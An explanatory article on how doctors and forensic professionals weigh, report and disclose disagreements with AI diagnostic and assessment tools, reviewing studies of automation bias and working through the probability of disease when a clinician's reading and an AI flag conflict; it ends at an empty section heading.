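# When Professionals Disagree with an AI Assessment: Deference, Reporting and Disclosure

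## The professional, the AI assessment and the duties in play

Doctors, social workers, forensic examiners and expert witnesses increasingly form their judgements alongside software that produces its own conclusion about the same case. Expert witnesses are specialists who give opinion evidence in court, and their duty to the court outranks any duty to the party paying them. The software's conclusion, called an AI assessment, may be a diagnosis, a risk score, a fingerprint match, a valuation or a whole written opinion. A divergence occurs when it differs from the professional's own conclusion on the same question. Professions have long had customs for handling differences between colleagues, but those customs depend on both parties being responsible for their opinions, which software is not.

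### One scan, three questions

Suppose a patient comes into an emergency department at night after a fall. The on-call radiologist reads the head CT as normal, but software that analysed the same images has flagged a bleed inside the skull. *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* (Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma, 2026) starts from a similar situation, and it is a realistic one. *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms* (Järlevi, Lindbom and colleagues, 2026) tested three tools on 3,902 head CTs from a Stockholm emergency hospital, 176 of which showed a bleed. The on-call radiologist, usually a trainee, had missed 24 of the 176. The best tool flagged 17 of those 24, but it also flagged 39 scans with no bleed, marking such things as calcifications, surgical material and the normal membrane between the two halves of the brain.

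Flags on scans that the first reader had called normal marked a real bleed 17 times and were false alarms up to 39 times, since some of the false flags may have been on scans that the radiologist also wrongly called positive. The tools ran after the fact, so no radiologist in the study had to respond to a flag. The researchers counted a scan as normal when both radiologists and all three tools had passed it, so these figures leave out any bleed that everyone missed.

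The radiologist with the flagged scan has to decide whether it shows a bleed, shows no bleed, or is uncertain. Adopting the flag because the software produced it is deference, while looking at the flag and keeping to "normal" is an override. She then has to decide whether her report will mention that the software reached a different result. Leaving that out is called setting aside a divergence. Whether the patient learns that software analysed the scan at all is a question of disclosure of AI use, which means telling a patient, client or court that one used AI, for what and how.

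These three questions are easy to confuse, but they can have different answers. A report can include a standard line about AI assistance without saying that the radiologist and the software disagreed. A professional who uses AI only to find, filter or summarise material (research-only use) may have no AI assessment to disagree with, but the question of disclosure remains. The Medical Council of New Zealand's *Guidance on using artificial intelligence (AI) in patient care* (2026) sets a different condition for each duty. It says doctors should check AI output, as far as is reasonably practicable, before using it in care. They should record their reasoning when they don't follow an AI recommendation and this has significant implications for the patient. They must explicitly inform the patient when high-risk AI influences a clinical decision, whether or not they agreed with the AI.

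### What kind of software gave the answer

The kind of AI that produced the contrary result matters a great deal. The World Medical Association's *Statement on Artificial and Augmented Intelligence in Medical Care* (2025) distinguishes narrow AI, which does one clearly defined job, from generative AI, which writes new content such as a draft treatment plan.

The head-scan tools are of the narrow kind. Their makers trained neural networks on CT scans that radiologists had labelled, then fixed the threshold at which the software raises a flag. Because a given version doesn't change, users can know in advance roughly how often it errs and can judge a surprising flag against that record. In the Stockholm data, the best tool had a sensitivity of 90.3% (the share of real bleeds it flagged) and a specificity of 99.0% (the share of bleed-free scans it left alone). The other two reached sensitivities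 of only 61.4% and 63.6%. All three had regulatory clearance in Europe and the United States, so clearance is a poor guide to how good a tool is.

A general chatbot offers less of this, because its answer to the same question can change. In *Variation in Large Language Model Recommendations in Challenging Inpatient Management Scenarios*, Landon, Savage and colleagues (2025) put four difficult hospital cases to six language models, five times each. The models differed from one another, as six doctors probably would. More surprisingly, individual models often changed their recommendation when given the same prompt again.

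*Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models* (Suzuki, 2026) reports a larger test, in which seven commercial models, each reached through two access routes, received the same 70 requests five times a day for two days. Each request asked whether public documents about a blood glucose meter met a particular requirement. Ten of the fourteen combinations of model and route changed at least one verdict within a single day, and twelve did so over the two days. The least consistent changed its verdict on 18 of the 70 requests in one day. One requirement was that a study include at least two meters, with ten measurements per glucose level on each. In one run, a model answered "Satisfied", quoting a study with ten meters. In another run that day, it answered "Not satisfied", quoting a different study in the same document, and in the other three it answered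 "Cannot determine".

A professional who asked only once would have seen one of these three answers and might well have taken it for *the* AI assessment. Whether it diverged from her own judgment would have depended on which run she got.

This instability isn't inherent in language models. Suzuki also ran an open model on his own hardware, with software that makes each answer independent of the other requests the server is handling, and all 700 outputs were byte-for-byte identical. With that protection off and eight senders active at once, the same model changed its verdict on 5 of the 70 requests. The study measured only repeatability, and a model can repeat a wrong answer. It also concerned regulatory paperwork rather than patients, so the rates may not carry over to a clinic.

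### Four duties

The General Medical Council's *Understanding doctors' experiences of using artificial intelligence (AI) in the UK* describes a 2023–24 survey by the Alan Turing Institute in which doctors were uncertain about their professional responsibilities when using AI. Four duties are relevant to the case. Each has some basis in the World Medical Association's *International Code of Medical Ethics* (2022), though the code does not group them this way.

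The first duty is competence and care. Under the code, a physician's primary duty is to promote the patient's health through competent and timely care, and to consult someone better qualified when a problem exceeds their own capacity. For the radiologist, this means reading the scan accurately by any good means available, plausibly including a tool that catches bleeds she and her colleagues miss.

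Physicians must also always exercise independent judgement and certify only what they have personally verified. Under the Association's later statement on AI, a licensed physician reviews AI outputs and keeps final authority over them before they affect care. Doctors seem to agree in principle. Pulse Today quotes a Turing survey finding that only 1% would follow the AI's judgement if they disagreed with it. However, this reflects what doctors expect they would do, which may not match how they respond to a flag on the screen.

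The duty of candour applies to both what physicians tell patients and what they record. The code gives patients a right to be informed in every phase of care and requires physicians to keep accurate documentation. It predates current AI guidance and leaves open whether an accurate record includes a software result that the physician looked at and rejected.

The last duty is answerability to the person affected. Pozzi and colleagues describe it as being able to reconstruct, for the patient, the reasons behind a chosen course of action. This requires more than liability, since a radiologist who only accepted an AI flag can be fully liable for the conclusion and still have no reasons to give for it. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Integrating image analysis artificial intelligence with radiology reporting workflows (RIS and PACS)*, a consultation draft, leaves medicolegal responsibility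 for reading an image with the radiologist whether or not AI played a part. In a survey of the British public reported by King's Health Partners (2026), 34% would chiefly hold the treating professional responsible if AI missed a problem on a scan, against 24% for the hospital trust and 6% for the developer.

### How the duties collide

In an easy case, the radiologist can meet all four duties without conflict. She looks again at the marked spot, sees the bleed she had overlooked, corrects the report and can explain why. The duties can conflict when the second look doesn't settle whether there is a bleed.

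Suppose she sees what she takes to be a calcification. If she reports a bleed anyway because she thinks missing one would be worse, she has certified something she did not verify, and the patient may get a repeat scan and lose a needed blood thinner over a finding that nobody believes. If she overrides the flag and leaves it out, she has followed her own judgement, but the emergency doctor deciding whether to send the patient home doesn't know that a contrary result exists. Reporting the flag satisfies candour but compromises care somewhat. A line such as "AI flagged haemorrhage, not confirmed" encourages further scans, and in the Stockholm sample the best tool would have generated up to 39 such lines in five months for bleeds that were not there. Järlevi and colleagues note that human readers could often dismiss these false flags easily, which makes routinely reporting every one look wasteful,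 but a radiologist would also find it easy to dismiss a flag when she was wrong to do so.

Or suppose she sees nothing at the marked spot but knows that this tool has found bleeds that experienced readers missed. Her duty of care now favours caution, perhaps asking a colleague to look at the scan or repeating it before discharge. She could tell the patient that the software has a good record and that she would rather be safe, but not what is wrong with the scan. If she reports only what she can explain from the images, she will report the scan as normal and may send home a patient who is bleeding.

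The timing of the AI result sets the duty to work quickly against the duty to judge independently. The Royal College of Radiologists wants the AI analysis available before the human reader starts, which helps urgent cases reach the top of the list. For trainees, however, it wants the AI's marks hidden until they have formed their own reading. The concern is that seeing the AI's answer early influences what the reader then sees, an effect closely related to automation bias (the tendency to give an automated result more weight than the evidence warrants).

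### Mistake, malfunction or disagreement

What the radiologist should do depends partly on why she and the software differ. Kempt, Heilinger and Nagel (2022), in *I'm afraid I can't let you do that, Doctor*, sort such conflicts by cause. In a *mistake*, the physician has misused the system or misread the evidence. In a *malfunction*, the system is in error. In a *disagreement*, both have adequate, error-free grounds for incompatible conclusions.

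Their example is a physician who uses a diagnostic system as a second opinion on three patients with possible breast cancer. For one patient, the physician makes a mistake by copying the wrong treatment history from the file and planning a first-time treatment, while the system's output correctly refers to the earlier therapy. For another, the system reports a late-stage cancer with very little chance of recovery, but the patient has no complaints, and it soon becomes clear that the system malfunctioned and misread the images. For the third, the physician finds no cancer and the system finds an early one. The physician can see how the system might have reached this result and isn't certain enough to reject it outright, so only this conflict is a disagreement.

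Sorting the cases matters because the remedies differ. If one side has erred, the physician should find the error and take the other side. In a disagreement, where there is no error to find, Kempt and colleagues leave the decision to the physician, who alone can bear responsibility for it. But the physician must have adequate reasons for rejecting a reasonable AI result, and they consider rejecting it without such reasons as problematic as brushing aside a colleague's second opinion. They base this duty on ethics rather than on any superior knowledge in the machine, and it applies even if the physician is willing to take all the blame.

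They are uneasy about the word "disagreement", because a pattern detector does not know what its patterns represent, and one cannot disagree with something that does not understand what it says. Treating every conflict as a disagreement would also put the burden of proof on the physician, even when the system may only have misread a shadow. So they reserve *meaningful* disagreement for cases in which the physician can understand how the result came about and see it as an assessment of evidence. A flag with no visible basis would not qualify.

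The head scan could fall under any of the three headings. The radiologist may have overlooked a thin rim of blood, the tool may have marked a calcification, or there may be a faint density on which competent readers would disagree. But the categories fit real scans imperfectly. A tool with 99% specificity wrongly flags about one bleed-free scan in a hundred while working exactly as its maker intends. Under the scheme this is a malfunction, because the error is the system's, but it is quite unlike the software failures, gradual drift and version changes that the Royal College of Radiologists wants departments to watch for, which someone can trace and repair. Both sides can also be partly wrong. *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection* describes a scan on which the radiologist missed a small bleed and the software found part of it but labelled it as the wrong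 type.

Some disagreements are only partly about the facts. Pozzi and Jongsma, in *Embracing Human-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, describe a 68-year-old patient whose symptoms could come from the heart or the gut. The doctor suspects the gut and suggests outpatient follow-up, while the software's output is a high probability of a cardiac event and a recommendation to admit. The disagreement might be over the diagnosis or over how much risk justifies admission, and checking for errors would help only with the diagnosis.

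The larger difficulty is that when the flag appears, the radiologist can't tell whether the cause is a mistake, a malfunction or a disagreement, because in each case she sees a mark on a scan she thinks is normal. She has to investigate before she can classify the divergence. In Stockholm, establishing who had been right took a manual review of 385 scans, with a neuroradiologist settling the doubtful ones. With a chatbot, the easiest first step is to ask again, since the divergence may vanish on the next run. A chatbot will also supply reasons on request, but a plausible reason from one run is weak evidence of what the answer rests on, so it may not meet the condition for a meaningful disagreement. In Suzuki's results, the passages quoted as evidence changed on more requests than the verdict did in most of the commercial set-ups, sometimes while the verdict stayed the same.

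## How seeing the AI's answer changes the professional's own judgement

The radiologist in the head-CT case had called the scan normal before she saw the flag, so she had her own opinion to compare with it. Many professionals see the AI assessment as soon as they open a case, so they form their view with it in mind, and some of what they conclude comes from the software. This is often useful, but it can also lead to automation bias.

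### Anchoring, searching and checking

The process usually starts with anchoring, in which a number or diagnosis that people see early pulls their later estimates towards it. Psychologists measure this pull as the *weight of advice*. If someone's initial estimate is *I*, the advice is *A* and the final estimate is *F*, the weight is (*F* − *I*) / (*A* − *I*). It is 0 if they ignore the advice and 1 if they adopt it completely.

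Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI estimate on the screen. In a statistical model of the final answers, the expert's own earlier estimate had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's had 0.44. On those weights, an expert who estimated 20% alone and then saw an AI estimate of 40% would answer about 29%. That would move the sample from unsuitable to suitable for one kind of DNA sequencing, which needs at least 25% tumour cells, even though the expert did not adopt the AI's figure.

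Averaging two independent and equally good estimates is sensible, so giving the AI nearly half the weight isn't a mistake in itself. But this AI was highly accurate on only about half of the images, and the experts moved towards its poor estimates too. They gave the poor estimates less weight, so they may have sensed a problem, but they didn't disregard them.

Once people have a plausible answer, they also tend to look less hard for evidence against it. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, quotes the psychologist Linda Skitka and colleagues, who argued that automated cues make people less likely to seek other diagnostic information or to think in a complex way about the information they have.

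Whether a professional catches a wrong answer depends on how hard it is to check. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, contrasts a flagged spot on a mammogram, which a reader can inspect easily, with a chatbot's diagnosis, which takes much the same reasoning to check as to reach independently. Sánchez hypothesizes that this difference explains why AI has helped more with images than with open-ended diagnosis. Consistent with this, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that people defer more to an output when it is harder to verify.

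Time pressure makes it harder to check the AI's answer. Rosbach and colleagues put a ten-second countdown on half of the images. The experts abandoned a correct judgement for a wrong AI one 19 times both with and without the countdown, but their answers in those cases were off by an average of 28 percentage points with it and 19 without it.

### Errors of commission and omission

Following wrong automated advice is a commission error, and missing a problem because the system did not flag it is an omission error. The distinction comes from aviation psychology. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes an experiment in which Skitka, Mosier and Burdick put 80 students in a basic flight simulator and gave half of them an automated aid. The students with the aid had a much lower response rate than those who relied on their instruments alone.

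In *Automation*, researchers tested whether people in simulators become complacent even without an aid by presenting the same events with and without one. They concluded that having the aid caused the omission errors. People with the aid did modestly better on events where it worked properly, and clinicians today face roughly the same trade-off.

The clearest medical example of omission is an eye-tracking study that Sánchez reviews. Ten breast-screening readers from the National Health Service read 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. Their median sensitivity on cancers that the AI missed fell from 71% without the prompts to 39% with them. The size of the drop is uncertain because ten readers is very few and the researchers deliberately included many AI errors in the test set. But the result is worrying for anyone who relies on disagreement to catch mistakes, because when the software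 and the reader both miss a cancer, there is no disagreement to prompt a second look.

### What happens when the advice is wrong

The best-known demonstration of commission errors in radiology predates the current generation of chatbots in clinics. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested score on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. Sánchez gives the results by experience:

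| Readers | Correct ratings, right suggestion | Correct ratings, wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The researchers, rather than an AI, made up the suggestions, but the radiologists believed that they came from a new AI product. The experiment shows how radiologists respond to advice they think is from an AI, under conditions quite unlike a clinic. In the main set, 30% of the suggestions were wrong, far more than a tool in clinical use would get wrong, and no patient was at risk. The results therefore can't be used to estimate how often screening radiologists are misled. A lower error rate in practice would mean fewer chances to be misled, though it might also make radiologists trust each suggestion more.

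The table also has no column for radiologists reading alone, so it doesn't show how much of each fall comes from losing a correct suggestion rather than receiving a wrong one. Other studies suggest that wrong advice is worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulation with 223 healthcare professionals in which incorrect AI recommendations pushed accuracy significantly below the unaided baseline. *Black Box Warning* cites some evidence from outside the laboratory, in a study of electrocardiograms that software had wrongly labelled as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong label in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary treatment with heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners.

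In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 study in Pakistan, Qazi and colleagues tested whether doctors would do better if they knew about the problem and could choose whether to consult the AI. The 44 physicians had all completed a 20-hour course that included critical evaluation of AI output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

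Physicians who received error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those whose recommendations included planted errors scored 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points. That difference is averaged over all six cases, so if the harm was confined to the three with errors, it was about twice as large there. Training didn't fully protect these physicians from the errors, but the trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the training helped.

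Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, found a much larger effect, but only among less experienced residents. Twenty radiology residents read reports of 15 invented breast-imaging cases, each with an AI estimate of the risk of cancer. Residents in their first three years made the correct management decision 77.3% of the time when the estimate was appropriate and 45.3% when it was misleading. In malignant cases, those figures were 92% and 48%. Residents in their fourth and fifth years did about equally well with either kind of estimate, at 90.7% and 89.3%. Because the residents read text rather than images, the study tests how they act on a report more than how they read a mammogram. It also defined correct decisions by the consensus of two radiologists.

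A professional who agrees with a wrong AI hasn't always been influenced by it, though. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 family doctors carried out 260 voice consultations with simulated patients. In some, an AI assistant displayed possible diagnoses during the conversation. In the others, it ran in the background, hidden from the doctor. When the assistant's leading suggestion was wrong, doctors gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8% of the time if they could see it and 38.8% of the time if they couldn't. Difficult cases evidently lead people and software to some of the same mistakes, so counting every shared error as automation bias would greatly overstate that bias.

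The 17-point gap between those figures wasn't statistically significant, so it may reflect over-reliance or chance. The assistant raised the share of consultations in which the doctor's top three diagnoses included the correct one, from 62.3% to 74.6%. That comparison somewhat favours the tool, because the unassisted doctors weren't allowed to look anything up. The tool's maker, Medsys AI, is also among the authors' affiliations. Still, a tool can mislead doctors in particular cases and make them more accurate overall.

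The most encouraging result concerns sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) gave 228 US critical care physicians complicated cases and asked them to choose a combination of fluids and blood-pressure drugs. Five specialists had rated every option beforehand. The AI did poorly on these cases, and always following its recommendation would have produced an optimal choice only 31.8% of the time. Physicians who saw the recommendation made an optimal choice 56.3% of the time. Without AI the figure was 47.1%, but the study couldn't establish that seeing the recommendation had improved on this.

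Physicians who saw the AI's plan chose exactly that plan 26.8% of the time, compared with 8.0% for those who hadn't seen it. This increase was not reliably smaller when the plan was bad, so some physicians probably did over-rely on it. Others chose a similar plan, for example by keeping the recommended fluids and changing the drugs. When the advice was poor, these adjusted plans were optimal much more often than plans that differed more from the AI's. Several physicians wrote that the advice had made them think harder about the patient. One explained, "I felt like someone else was watching over me judging my decision."

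A contrary AI assessment can lead a professional to a third answer that is better than both the AI's and their own first one, instead of a simple choice between the two. This is probably easier with treatment plans, which come in degrees and can be partly corrected, than for a radiologist who has to report either a bleed or no bleed.

Doctors who are unsure rely on advice, and a colleague's wrong opinion can mislead them just as an AI's can. Sánchez cites an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which physicians received the same incorrect advice labelled as coming from either an AI or a human expert, and it reduced their accuracy by a similar amount under both labels. According to *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026), people had written all of the advice in that experiment.

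### Ignoring advice that is right

People also make the opposite error of relying too little on the AI. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 physicians to work through complex written cases with their usual resources, either alone or with GPT-4 as well. As Sánchez reports, the median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

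Goh and colleagues suggested that physicians may have prompted the model badly, anchored on their own first ideas, or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted those ideas. The trial didn't test any of these explanations. If the second or third is right, the physicians anchored on their own answer rather than the AI's.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) reports a similar pattern among cadets at the US Military Academy and members of the public. Participants made an identification, then received AI advice that sometimes contradicted it. Both groups rejected correct advice significantly more often than they switched to incorrect advice. Rosbach and colleagues also thought their pathologists were reluctant to accept contrary suggestions, whether right or wrong. In 560 assisted estimates, the experts moved across the 25% threshold to agree with the AI only 67 times, correcting an error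 in 29 cases and abandoning a correct answer in 38.

The 38 cases give the 7% rate of automation bias that Rosbach and colleagues report. The figure is hard to interpret. Its denominator includes all the images on which the AI was right, so the risk when the AI was wrong must have been higher. But the experts never did a second reading without AI, and some would presumably have changed their minds after two weeks anyway.

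These results contrast with the mammography experiment, in which most readers went along with wrong suggestions. One plausible reason is that the cadets and pathologists had committed to an answer before they saw the AI's, whereas the radiologists had a suggestion to work from. The experiments differ in too many other ways to establish this, but it is one argument for reading the case before looking at the AI's answer. Accepting wrong suggestions and rejecting correct ones also call for opposite corrections. Telling doctors to be more sceptical of AI would have helped some of Qazi's participants but might have made Goh's perform worse. Both groups lacked a good way to tell which suggestions to believe.

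### Fingerprints, faces and psychological assessments

A study of fingerprint examiners avoids a main weakness of the medical experiments, because its participants didn't know they were being studied. When police find a print at a crime scene, software searches a database and returns a ranked list of similar prints, and an examiner compares each with the one from the scene. Dror and Wertheim (2011), in *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability*, inserted altered lists into the normal casework of 23 qualified examiners, each of whom made about 2,400 comparisons. The researchers moved the true match to the top or bottom of the list, changed the software's similarity scores, or did both.

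When software gave fingerprint examiners a ranked list of candidates, the position of the true match affected whether they missed it, especially when they spent little time on the comparison. False identifications clustered near the top of the list, and examiners made some of them even though the correct print was further down. The similarity scores attached to the candidates had no such effect. Someone who is on guard against an explicit AI verdict may not think of a sorted list as advice.

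Results for faces are more mixed. Stewart and Kukucka (2025), in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, asked 149 members of the public to compare a photograph of a robber with three candidates, none of whom was the robber. Each candidate had a randomly assigned "confidence score" of 98, 90 or 84. Participants rated the face with the highest score as most similar to the robber, at 4.2 out of 7 against 3.2 for the face with the lowest. But they were no more likely to pick that person as the culprit. The participants weren't trained examiners, and only 21 of the 149 passed the attention check, so this is weak evidence that the scores don't affect decisions. Fysh and Bindemann (2018), in *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, did find an effect on decisions. Across three experiments, people were less accurate at judging whether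 two faces matched when an on-screen label was wrong.

There is little evidence on forensic psychology. van Zyl (2026), in *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*, warns that psychologists are prone to both commission and omission errors, but relies on medical experiments as evidence. The nearest direct evidence is on autism diagnosis. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians were right 62.5% of the time when the software suggested the correct diagnosis and 40.0% when it suggested the wrong one. They tended to feel more confident when they used the software, whether or not it was right. A psychologist writing a court report often has no scan to recheck or biopsy to wait for. If deference increases when checking is harder, the problem is likely to be worse in such work, but nobody seems to have measured it.

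### Do experience and explanations help?

Experience helps professionals rely less on the AI, though how much it helps varies a lot between studies. In the mammography experiment, very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions more than twice as often as inexperienced ones, but they still gave the wrong rating in more than half of those cases. The pathologists were divided into four bands of experience. Their reliance on the AI, measured on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by 0.06 with each step up, so it was about 0.18 lower in the most experienced group than in the least experienced.

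By contrast, the senior residents studied by Dusunceli Atman and colleagues were almost unaffected, although they were still in training. This is probably because the AI's errors were easy to spot. The misleading risk estimates were 33 to 80 percentage points away from the appropriate ones, and the reports already described the findings in words. Senior residents gave the misleading estimates a median confidence of 1 out of 5, while juniors gave them 3. Experience seems to protect people when they know enough to recognise the error, which is least likely in the hard cases where they most want help. Dusunceli Atman and colleagues acknowledge that experience can also make people too quick to dismiss a correct alert.

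The other common remedy is to have the software explain its answer, so that the professional can spot bad reasoning. Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, describe the effects of explanations on reliance and performance as often mixed and inconsistent across studies. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research that explanations can increase over-reliance but reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with solving the task alone, which may explain the inconsistency.

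An explanation should therefore help when it gives the professional something to check. If the software outlines a suspected bleed, for example, the radiologist can look there for blood. A fluent paragraph about why a patient's symptoms suggest lupus may not help, because judging it requires most of the work of making the diagnosis. Sánchez adds that many explanations are approximations that a separate method computes after the prediction, and that different methods can give contradictory explanations for the same result. A doctor may find such an explanation convincing even though it has little to do with how the software reached its answer.

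Rosbach's pathologists had explanations on the screen, including marks showing which cells the AI had detected, but their judgements still shifted toward the AI's estimates. Every assisted reading included the explanations, so they may have reduced this effect without removing it. A softer presentation did not help in the sepsis study either. Physicians who saw several options to consider made optimal choices 47.9% of the time, and those who saw only options to avoid did so 42.9% of the time, significantly less often than the 56.3% with a single recommendation.

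A warning about the particular case looks more promising. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a follow-up trial with 72 physicians trained in AI, Qazi and colleagues again planted errors in three of six ChatGPT recommendations. One group also saw the model's general accuracy on benchmarks and a traffic light for each recommendation, based on ratings from three other language models, which in effect showed them which recommendations to check most carefully. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). But other models can probably catch a planted error more easily than a natural one, which they might share, and a green light on a shared error could make the physician's judgement worse.

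None of these remedies does much for omission errors, in which people miss a problem because the system didn't flag it. In a flight-simulator study, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that training about automation bias reduced commission errors, in which people follow a wrong recommendation, but not omission errors. Two-person crews did no better than people working alone on either type of error. Training probably helps less with omission errors because there is no recommendation to be suspicious of.

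### Agreement without an independent view

Hardly any doctors in the Turing survey expected to follow the AI against their own judgement, but the experiments suggest that seeing the AI's answer can influence that judgement itself. The survey's question misses this influence because it assumes that the doctor has reached a separate conclusion and still holds it after seeing the AI's. A professional who has anchored on the AI's answer can honestly say that she has never deferred to it against her own judgement, because the judgement she formed already agreed with it.

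Seeing the AI's answer first can hide how much a professional disagreed with it. The pathologist who would have said 20% reports 29% after seeing the AI's 40%. Her own estimate was 20 points below the AI's, but the two reports differ by only 11. If the form records only whether the sample is above 25%, the reports will match.

The professional may also feel surer of her answer. Rosbach's experts were more confident with the AI than without it (3.64 versus 3.30 on a five-point scale), and those who felt more confident while using it tended to rely on it more. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents reassessed mammograms after seeing an AI result. When they changed their confidence but not their rating, the main reason they gave was that they trusted the AI more than their first judgement. Some of the resident's confidence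 in such a case comes from the AI, even though on paper it looks like two opinions that agree.

Asking the professional afterwards what she saw may not recover her original view. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that airline-style cockpit automation could affect pilots' accounts of their own decisions. Pilots were likely to "remember" cues that they had expected but that had never appeared. In the same way, a radiologist could sincerely recall seeing a faint density before the software marked it, even if she hadn't. Unless she wrote down her reading before the mark appeared, no one, including her, can establish whether she would have disagreed.

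## How much weight a divergent AI result deserves

A radiologist who recorded a scan as "normal" before the software flagged it at least knows that she and the software disagree, but she still has to decide how much the flag should change her assessment. A good way to start is to treat the flag like a blood test, as evidence with a known error rate, and work out how likely the disease is given both her reading and the flag.

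### A worked example

Suppose 10% of the patients who get a certain scan have the disease. The doctor has a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.90. The AI has 0.90 for both, so it is slightly more accurate. The doctor reads a scan as negative, but the AI flags it.

Out of 10,000 such patients, 1,000 have the disease. The doctor misses 150 of them and correctly clears 8,100 of the other 9,000, so 150 of her 8,250 negative readings (1.8%) are wrong. If the AI's errors are independent of hers, it flags 135 of the 150 patients she missed and 810 of the 8,100 she correctly cleared. Of those 945 patients, 135 (14.3%) have the disease.

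Bayes' rule gives the same answer in terms of odds. Each result multiplies the odds of disease by its likelihood ratio, which is how often that result occurs in people with the disease divided by how often it occurs in people without it:

1/9 × (0.15/0.90) × (0.90/0.10) = 1/6

Odds of 1 to 6 are a probability of one in seven, so the doctor's "no" is still right six times out of seven, even though the AI's flag multiplied the odds of disease by nine. Someone who simply sided with the more accurate reader would usually get a case like this wrong. The flag alone would put the probability at 50%, but the doctor's negative reading is also evidence, and it lowers the probability to about 14%.

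Deciding whether to order another test is different from deciding which diagnosis is more likely. If the test would settle whether the patient has the disease, it is worth doing when the probability of disease times the harm of missing it exceeds the probability of no disease times the harm of a needless test. The last column of the table below gives the break-even point.

| Evidence | Probability of disease | Test if a miss is worse than a needless test by more than |
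|---|---|---|
| Doctor's "no" alone | 1.8% | 54 times |
| Doctor's "no", AI flag, independent errors | 14.3% | 6 times |
| Doctor's "no", AI flag, AI catches half of the doctor's misses | 8.5% | 10.8 times |

Most doctors would probably think that missing a bleed inside the skull is more than six times as bad as an unnecessary repeat scan. Far fewer would say it is more than 54 times as bad. So it is consistent for the doctor to believe that the scan is normal and still order another test because of the flag.

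The last row drops the assumption of independent errors, which is often unrealistic because a faint abnormality or a blurred image is hard for everyone. Here the AI catches only 75 of the 150 patients the doctor misses, while its false-alarm rate stays at 10%. Its overall sensitivity can still be 0.90 if it does very well on the cases she catches. The doctor needs to know how often the tool is right when she is wrong, and she can't get that from a published overall accuracy figure.

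### Flags on scans that a person has cleared

Studies of pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lungs, suggest that radiologists and AI make partly different errors. In *External validation of a commercial AI system for pulmonary embolism detection*, the AI missed 7 clots and raised 36 false alarms, while radiologists missed 17 clots and raised 12 false alarms. Together they missed 2 clots and raised 5 false alarms. Combining them could hardly have removed so many errors if both had mostly been wrong on the same scans.

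The value of a single divergence varies widely, though. *Retrospective batch analysis to evaluate the diagnostic accuracy* covers 3,316 scans for suspected embolism, on which the AI and the original report differed 95 times. Re-reading showed that the radiologists had missed 60 clots and the AI had raised only 2 false alarms, so when the AI flagged a clot the radiologists hadn't reported, it was almost always right. The radiologists were also usually right when only they reported a clot, since the AI had missed 23 clots and they had reported 9 that weren't there.

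The flags were less reliable on heart scans, where nobody was looking for lung clots. *Evaluation of AI-based detection of incidental pulmonary emboli in cardiac CT angiography* describes 17 scans that the AI flagged and whose reports seemed not to mention a clot. A second reading confirmed a clot in 12 of them. The original reports had mentioned two of those 12 clots, but the software searching the text missed them, so the AI was right in 10 of the 15 cases where it and the report actually disagreed.

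*AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026) compared AI findings with reports on 93,326 chest X-rays from five English hospital trusts. The AI findings and the reports differed on 28,261 X-rays, nearly a third. Expert readers reviewed 26,505 of these and found nothing to act on in 21,511. When AI findings differ from reports this often, a single difference is weak evidence that the report is wrong.

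A divergent AI result is still some evidence. Of the 558 patients who turned out to have lung cancer, 53 had an X-ray that the AI had marked abnormal and the human reader had called normal. The median time to diagnosis for these patients was 106 days, compared with 38 days for those whose X-ray both had called abnormal. But the AI may have marked something other than the cancer, since "abnormal" covered 29 kinds of finding, so the 53 cases can't all be counted as cancers that the AI found and people overlooked. Woznitza and colleagues knew of only a few cases in which the reader had definitely made an error.

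### Good reasons to depart from the AI

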